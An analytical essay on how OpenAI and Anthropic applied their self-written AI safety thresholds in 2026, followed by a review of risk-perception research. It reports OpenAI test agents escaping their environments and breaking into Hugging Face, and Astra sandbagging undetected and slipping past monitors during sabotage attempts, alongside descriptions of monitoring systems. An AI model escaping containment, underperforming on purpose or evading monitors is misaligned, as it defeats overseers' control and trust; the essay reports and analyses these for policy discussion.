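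However, perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that developers divide text into different pieces, called tokens, and that Anthropic's models use more of them per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 210 units. If the first divides the passage into 140 tokens and the second into 175, the first averages an error of 1.5 per token and the second 1.2. The second model looks closer to the limit although it is no better at prediction. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

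On 30 November OpenAI published a broader statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the safeguard requirement, which is an ordinary if-then commitment. But it is a fair warning about evolving limits, because developers who can raise a limit when they reach it are like a company that can rewrite its own promise.

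On the same day, Amodei (2026) went further towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a means of controlling the pace of the most advanced models. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit on its own and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much the collective action problem matters to Anthropic, which proposes a wait four to six times as long if its competitors must wait too.

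Dario Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. They also agree that lawsuits are not enough by themselves. One reason is that a company might not be able to pay for the harm it causes. For example, a hypothetical company could cause $500 billion of damage but pay only $20 billion before it went bankrupt.

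## Two AI thresholds reached in 2026

None of these proposals is law yet, so AI companies still apply thresholds they wrote themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Both companies then held back some of their work. How much credit the thresholds deserve for this depends on how much of its response each company had fixed beforehand rather than decided at the time.

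### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
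- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below. OpenAI used the same two conditions throughout August and September, so it did not change the threshold while testing Astra.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, so it had to work out much of the response in the weeks after the first worrying results.

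| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Disclosed that its models had broken into parts of another company, Hugging Face, during a test |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused work on the model that lacked new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
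| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion the night before announcing it. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier condition to meet than "has", and acting on it gave the company 25 days to prepare before confirming the result. Anthropic had taken the same approach to biological weapons in 2025, when it added safeguards without being sure its model needed them.

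It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. By the time it confirmed that the model was Critical, it also considered the safeguards good enough for release. On a strict reading, the duty to halt never took effect, because OpenAI had met the condition for lifting it before formally declaring that it applied. A looser reading favors OpenAI, which did much of what the rule was meant to achieve without waiting for it to apply.

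### The evidence about Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less text. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

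The first condition refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI has publicly described expert assessments of only two. It may have withheld more evidence because details of successful attacks would be dangerous. Outsiders can't check whether the condition was met, because the framework doesn't define how many systems are enough. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, so the vagueness is less troubling than if the company had used it to declare a model safe.

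### What the Hugging Face incident set off

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models that broke into its systems were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test, and Astra was not one of them. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests.

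The incident and the threshold each led to restrictions, and the two sets overlapped in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes it possible to separate most of them:

| Cause | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| The Hugging Face incident | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools, then cleared workloads one at a time; paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
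| The Critical threshold | Paused work on Astra that lacked the new controls; monitored all of Astra's use of tools; invited government agencies and safety organisations to test the model; limited access at release |
| Both, or unclear | Kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |

The two-week pause in training was therefore a response to an accident, not to a score on a test of dangerous skills. Painter had foreseen in 2025 that an incident would be the trigger.

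OpenAI's new monitoring system has a better-specified response than the rule for Critical models, with a defined trigger, deadline and set of responsible teams. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the default is to stop when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

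OpenAI had no comparable rule for deciding whether to release Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI's announcement gives no required score. An attacker with five independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^5). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also face separate filters and checks on suspicious accounts. Even so, a company that wanted its safeguards to pass a test would need to set the passing score beforehand.

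OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while attempting sabotage. Astra seemed much better behaved without instructions to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, Astra may also have drawn fewer warnings because it is better than Sol at concealing its reasoning.

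### Anthropic's research-automation threshold

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of AI research. If AI systems greatly accelerated AI development, all the other dangers in the company's policy could arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

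The other is a "dramatic acceleration", for which both of these must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

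"Double the rate" is easy to misread because gains in AI multiply. In the policy's illustration, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together match a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computing power with the old algorithms. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. Double the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in a single year, far more than the 18-fold gain from simply doubling 9.

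Doubling the productivity of researchers would have a much smaller effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which better algorithms depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In this model, algorithms improve faster by only the square root of any increase in researchers' work. Applied to Anthropic's illustration, with computing power still tripling each year, the model gives:

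- Researchers twice as productive: algorithms improve √2 = 1.41 times as fast, so the year's gain is 3 × 3^1.41, or about 14-fold.
- An 81-fold gain: algorithms must contribute 81 / 3 = 27 = 3^3, so they must improve three times as fast, which takes 3² = 9 times the research work.

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, and she thinks the current figure may be nearer 10, because the easiest discoveries are used up sooner when research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times as fast. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the equal weighting of labour and computing power is a guess.

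### How the wording changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, had no threshold for automated research. The company added one a year later and has rewritten it several times:

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerate progress |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Separates these into two thresholds with different safeguards |
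| February 2026 | 3.0 | Refers to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Specifies that this means progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Excludes cases where the overall pace is constant or slowing, however much AI contributes to it |

On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published its rewritten policy, version 3.0, and the current policy has no test based on entry-level work. The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic did not use its judgement about Opus 4.6 to avoid the work the old threshold required, which was a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its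 own. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway.

The April change resolved an ambiguity. In the simple model above, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth, much less than the transformation the threshold was meant to detect. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it probably was one, but it also ruled out the interpretation of the threshold that the company would have met much sooner.

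The July change is easier to dispute. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without help from AI, but with that help it has kept the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been. Version 3.4 does not count this, because Anthropic wants to detect acceleration that feeds on itself, and a steady pace may stay steady. That makes sense if the worry is speed, but AI would be doing much of the research in such a company, which matters to anyone worried about sabotage by AI. The policy's separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings should cover at least part of this danger.

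### The estimates near two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) highlighted the report's statement that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to the company's products and systems. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic held this rating with noticeably less conviction than before because its models had outgrown its best tests.

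The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

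METR also made its own assessment between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

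The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's baseline also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, which requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. METR's includes a period before late 2025 when Anthropic's progress was relatively slow, which may make the later acceleration look larger.

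METR was more confident about some of the causes, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings come close to satisfying the second part of Anthropic's definition, which requires only a plausible link to automated research and a trend that seems likely to continue.

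Side by side, the documents differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers:

| Document | Date in 2026 | Estimated speed-up | The threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, public version | August | Less than 2 | Not met |
| Risk Report, private version | August | Just below 2 | Factor of 2 plausibly exceeded |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Late September | At least 1.5 | – |
| METR's assessment and review | 5 November | About 2 | Plausibly met by July |
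| Anthropic's securities filing | Early November | – | May be met imminently |
| Amended securities filing | 10 November | – | Met |

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found METR's estimate surprising.

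An estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2. When estimates of asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of hitting Earth fell on both sides of 1 per cent, astronomers could compare three separate calculations, but Anthropic holds nearly all the data on its own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the company's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check.

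In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which a company can pass while the danger is still small. However, the review appeared twelve weeks after the Risk Report. If Anthropic was progressing at double its old pace, it made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in twenty-four weeks.

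### "Observe or expect"

In the first week of November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

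The current models could fall short of the threshold even though the company declared it met. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index. Its latest model gained 9 points in six months, a rate of 18 a year, or 1.8 times the old pace. Its researchers expect the next model to gain 11 points in the following six months, or 2.2 times the old pace. The company would then be below the threshold based on observed gains and above it only if the expected gains are counted.

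The threshold also measures the pace of a whole research programme, which no single model's score can show. This creates a problem elsewhere in the policy, because several of Anthropic's duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that the company concludes it has crossed this threshold. For instance, a heavily redacted Risk Report must have an outside review if it covers such a model. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it is unclear whether any existing model is highly capable and whether the company's next Risk Report must have that review. That report is due by mid-February 2027, so the answer should be clear by then.

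Cotra read the same policy alongside METR's public findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Relying on expectations let Anthropic agree with her about the outcome without saying whether its public statement in August had been wrong. It was also more cautious, since waiting for observed proof would have delayed the declaration. Securities law may also have contributed to the declaration, because investors can sue a company that understates a risk in a filing, but nobody has an obvious way to sue over an optimistic sentence in a voluntary safety report.

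### What Anthropic did next

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do about automated research. The company will pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It also aims to become better at finding flaws in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will publish the results in Risk Reports, which will have at least one independent reviewer.

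Few of these measures depend on crossing the threshold. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, seven months before its declaration, and was already publishing Risk Reports. In February it had dropped its promise to pause, so crossing the threshold triggered very little automatically.

On 30 November, twenty days after the amended filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

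Anthropic had not committed in writing to any of this. Its July policy leaves such a pause to the company's discretion and contains no test for ending one. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down in November 2026, but it is weak evidence that the threshold caused the company to do so, and it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what the company will do next time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

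### Taking a rule seriously but not literally

Mowshowitz has argued that AI companies treat such rules seriously but not literally. Both cases fit that description well. OpenAI delayed a valuable model and spent heavily on monitoring, but never stopped all work on it. Anthropic published a sabotage report that its threshold had not strictly required, and later delayed a training run that its policy would have allowed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also called the August report a moderately positive update, because the company had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

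The case for flexibility is strongest when the literal rule is bad. Nobody would be much safer if an ambiguous phrase in version 3.0 forced Anthropic to treat a modest speed-up as a crisis. The company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the people who wrote the first version in 2024 could hardly have foreseen every problem. Holding a company to a mistaken definition would also encourage other companies to write vaguer ones.

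But a rule that a company doesn't take literally protects outsiders only as long as its managers have good intentions and good judgement. A reader of Anthropic's policy in July could not have predicted either the date of the declaration or the response. The answer also depends heavily on which wording we apply to the evidence from 2026:

| Wording | Did Anthropic meet it? |
|---|---|
| AI can automate an entry-level researcher's work | Already hard to rule out in February |
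| AI doubles researchers' productivity (a possible reading of version 3.0) | Very probably, if the staff polls are even roughly right |
| Overall progress has observably doubled | Too close to call |
| Anthropic expects overall progress to double | Yes, by its own account |

Anthropic records each change to its policy and usually gives a reason, which is more than many companies do. It could also apply the old wording alongside the new for a year, as statistical agencies sometimes do when they redefine an economic index. Readers could then see whether the old threshold was a bad one that had been crossed without much danger, or whether the new one was simply more convenient.

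OpenAI has less of this problem because it kept its definition fixed, but it could still revise its response to a Critical model. On 18 August, during the slowdown, it said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. The new version could set out the safeguards it had to devise during August, so that a standard already exists for the next Critical model.

Part of Anthropic's difficulty is that so much depends on one number that nobody can measure well. Its policy mentions possibly adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For example, a reading of 1.5 might require an outside review, and 1.75 a stronger security standard, so that much less would depend on whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

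## How vivid threats distort judgement, and whether numbers help

Readings of 1.5 and 1.75 are useful only to people who respond to the difference between them. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people are worse at responding to such differences when a threat is frightening, and one reason for using risk indicators is to correct this error. Only some of the best-known experiments produced the same results when other researchers repeated them.

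### Availability

The availability heuristic is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named it in *Availability* (1973) and tested it with recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. One group of listeners recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones. Another group judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

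In the same paper, people judged whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most chose first because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but third is correct. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful repeat in 2016 with about 2,900 participants.

The results are better established than the explanation for them. Listeners remembered more of the famous names, so they may have judged by how many names they recalled rather than by how easy recall felt. Later experiments tried to isolate the feeling of ease. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, could account for all 200 significant findings in a review of these experiments.

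The evidence for the best-known application to risk has also weakened. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes. They suspected that newspaper coverage was a cause, as newspapers reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide although homicide killed 23 per cent fewer people. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed their data together with later German and Swiss studies. Media coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were biased in the same way only in the American data. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on the news. Nobody knows a victim of an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe,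 so news and fiction may have more influence on how people judge those risks.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1979 Slovic and colleagues reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League's members also gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, so they evidently meant something other than average deaths by "risky".

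Slovic's group had people rate hazards on many qualities, and by 1987 they had reduced 18 qualities of 81 hazards to two main factors. One was dread, which combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which covered hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. An AI catastrophe would probably rate high on both factors. The pattern is strong in average ratings, but the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that it explains much less of the differences between individuals.

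### When the probability stops mattering

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the probability increased, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people respond to whether an emotional outcome is possible but give little weight to how likely it is.

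In another of their experiments, participants chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. About a third preferred the kiss when both prizes were certain, but about two-thirds did when each had a 1 per cent chance. The study had only 40 participants, and when the Many Labs 2 project repeated it with more than 7,000, it found a very small difference in the opposite direction. The shock result may instead arise because people can multiply $20 by 1 per cent but don't know how to do the same with a shock, as Peter McGraw and colleagues proposed in 2010.

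The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called this pattern probability neglect and tested it on law students. He asked how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The median answers were:

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Graphic description |
|---|---|---|
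| 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |

With the graphic description, a tenfold increase in risk did not change the median. The average rose from about $133 to $241, so "neglect" is slightly too strong a word. But even with the plain description, the increase was far less than tenfold.

### Detailed scenarios

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 per cent. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. Naming specific causes made the same event seem more likely.

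Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) found a similar effect with a frightening example. They asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. The average was $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any reason, even though the second policy also covers terrorism. A rational buyer would never pay more for the narrower policy, though the gap is small and the purchase was hypothetical.

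Adding detail can even make a story seem more likely than one of its own parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. In the best-known example of this error, most people judge Linda, an invented woman with radical views, more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated a Linda experiment with 1,032 participants and found the same effect.

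Detail doesn't always raise estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual examples could lower them, because people then thought less about the common ones. Catastrophe scenarios, though, usually describe the most plausible route their writers can think of.

### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

Outside the laboratory, the most cited evidence that fear itself does damage comes from American driving in late 2001, when people avoided flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, reports that driving on rural interstate highways, where long journeys are common, had been growing by about 1 per cent a year. In the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2 per cent higher than a year earlier.

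Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes with the average for the previous five years, after allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001. He counted 317 extra crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 more by September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, those 1,505 extra crashes amount to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 deaths on the four hijacked planes. He stressed that this was an estimate and he could not exclude every other explanation.

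*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute that followed. Su and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that total American driving had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year for decades, so the 2.9 per cent rise that Gigerenzer had reported for all roads in late 2001 was ordinary. They found a significant increase in deaths only in the Northeast, where citations involving alcohol or drugs had also risen, and attributed the increase to stress. In 2012 Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with figures for each state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27.2 miles, against an average rise of 9.9 in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths had increased most where driving had increased most, not near New York.

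The reply makes it fairly likely that people drove more and that some died as a result, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 1,595. New airport checks had also made flying slower, so not everyone who drove did so out of fear. *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (Deonandan and Backwell, 2011) found little change in the death rate during the first 20 days, although minor injuries increased.

For fear to cause deaths in this way, people must also switch to a dangerous alternative. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6 per cent more bicycle journeys. They estimated 214 additional cycling casualties, most of them presumably non-fatal, and no increase in car casualties.

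### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

The American government introduced a public score for terrorism risk six months after the 2001 attacks, with five levels from green (low) to red (severe). Shapiro and Cohen explain in *Color Bind* (2007) that "risk" covered both the probability of an attack and its severity, and that the government published no criteria for what made a risk high. Yellow could therefore mean a likely small bomb or an unlikely large one. The American Psychological Association pointed this out within weeks of the system's introduction and suggested stating probability and severity separately.

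The public also had little to do when the colour changed. One official advisory suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID on their telephones. The designers had expected government agencies and local officials to spend a year writing their own measures for each level, but most turned to more urgent work. In 2003 polls, 73 per cent of respondents knew the current level, but only 9 per cent had changed their routines because of the alerts.

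From 2002 to mid-2007 the national level never fell below yellow, and it rose to orange eight times. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones. Trust also fell. In February 2003 the government lowered the level so that, when the Iraq war began, it could raise the level again without going to red. By August 2004, 40 per cent of Americans thought politics at least partly explained the increases. President Bush's approval rating rose by about 3 percentage points on average after each increase, which gave suspicious people a motive to point to.

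According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the alerts had worked reasonably well for emergency services, who knew roughly what each level required of them, but poorly for the public. Shapiro and Cohen had earlier found that many state and local officials had also stopped paying much attention. The 2009 reviewers split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but agreed that any colour system needed major reform, including a reliable way to lower the level.

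The US government dropped its colour-coded terrorism alerts in April 2011. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the threat level had not changed since 2006. The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) promised alerts only when there was a specific or credible threat, each with a summary of the danger, steps people could take and an end date.

The replacement still contained no probability, and publishing one might not have saved the old system. Terrorists can change their plans after an alert, so nobody can tell from a quiet month whether the warning was wrong or had worked. The lack of planned responses was easier to fix. Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the federal government negotiate a set of measures for each alert level with states and companies beforehand. France and Spain already had such plans, in which a change of level triggered specific actions such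 as extra security checks.

### Do numbers correct the errors?

The case for using numbers against vivid fears depends on four claims:

1. Vivid threats lead people to misjudge probabilities or ignore them.
2. Analysts can estimate the probability in a way that vividness affects less.
3. People who see the estimate will take it into account.
4. They will then make better decisions.

The experiments give reasonable support to the claim that vividness distorts judgement, but Pachur's results and the failed kiss experiment show the distortion is less general than textbooks suggest.

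Whether analysts do better depends on how they get their estimates. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's impact probability from its orbit, so a frightening picture of the crater can't change it. Specialists who estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack have to imagine the attack, and a carefully drawn diagram may distort their estimates further. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. With the full tree, people assigned about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that share should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches. Splitting one branch into two made its contents seem more important, as naming separate causes of death did for Tversky and Koehler's students. A modeller who draws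 six routes to a pandemic and one box for everything else should therefore expect the six to get too much probability.

The weakest claim is that people will use a number once they see it. Participants in the shock and arsenic experiments saw the exact probability, but it hardly affected many of their answers. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) found that people shown only accident probabilities had trouble telling a very safe chemical plant from a much more dangerous one. People did better with detailed comparisons to familiar risks, such as car accidents. Gigerenzer offers one such comparison when he says that a nonstop flight carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. He believes such facts help people control their first reactions, but his study of road deaths does not test this.

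A threshold with a pre-committed response avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to feel the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million at the time. The river town's duty officer only has to read the gauge and give the order. But the council still has to choose a sensible threshold, and it may be choosing in the week after a flood, when the danger is still vivid. The United States designed its colour-coded alerts in the months after 11 September, and officials kept the power to change the level whenever they thought it necessary. An indicator that officials can change so freely does little to keep fear or political convenience out of their decisions.

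### Choosing what to measure

Salience can also determine which threats an institution creates indicators for, before anyone estimates a probability. If the river town installs a gauge because everyone remembers the flood of 1987, its readings may be excellent, but nobody could tell from them that the corroding tank at the chemical store is more dangerous.

AI developers make this choice when they decide which risks belong in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable: AI adds to it, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible route to the harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. The list sets no minimum probability, and the Forum says an unlikely risk can still be credible. Analysts may start with a known kind of catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and work out how AI could contribute. They establish that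 a route is credible largely by describing it in detail, and detail also makes a scenario seem more likely than it is.

The developers may still have chosen well. The requirement that AI must add to the risk excludes many frightening threats, and pandemics have in fact caused enormous harm. Cyberattacks are less vivid than plagues, but most frameworks set a threshold for them, and the events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest that this was sensible. The automation of AI research is hardly vivid to most people, but it may be very salient to AI researchers, who watch models take over parts of their work every day. The developers write the frameworks, and their fears differ from the public's.

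Anthropic's policy changes in February 2026 are a useful test, because a company rarely removes a frightening risk from its list. The new policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations, though Williams and Freund note that cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic did not explain the removals in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

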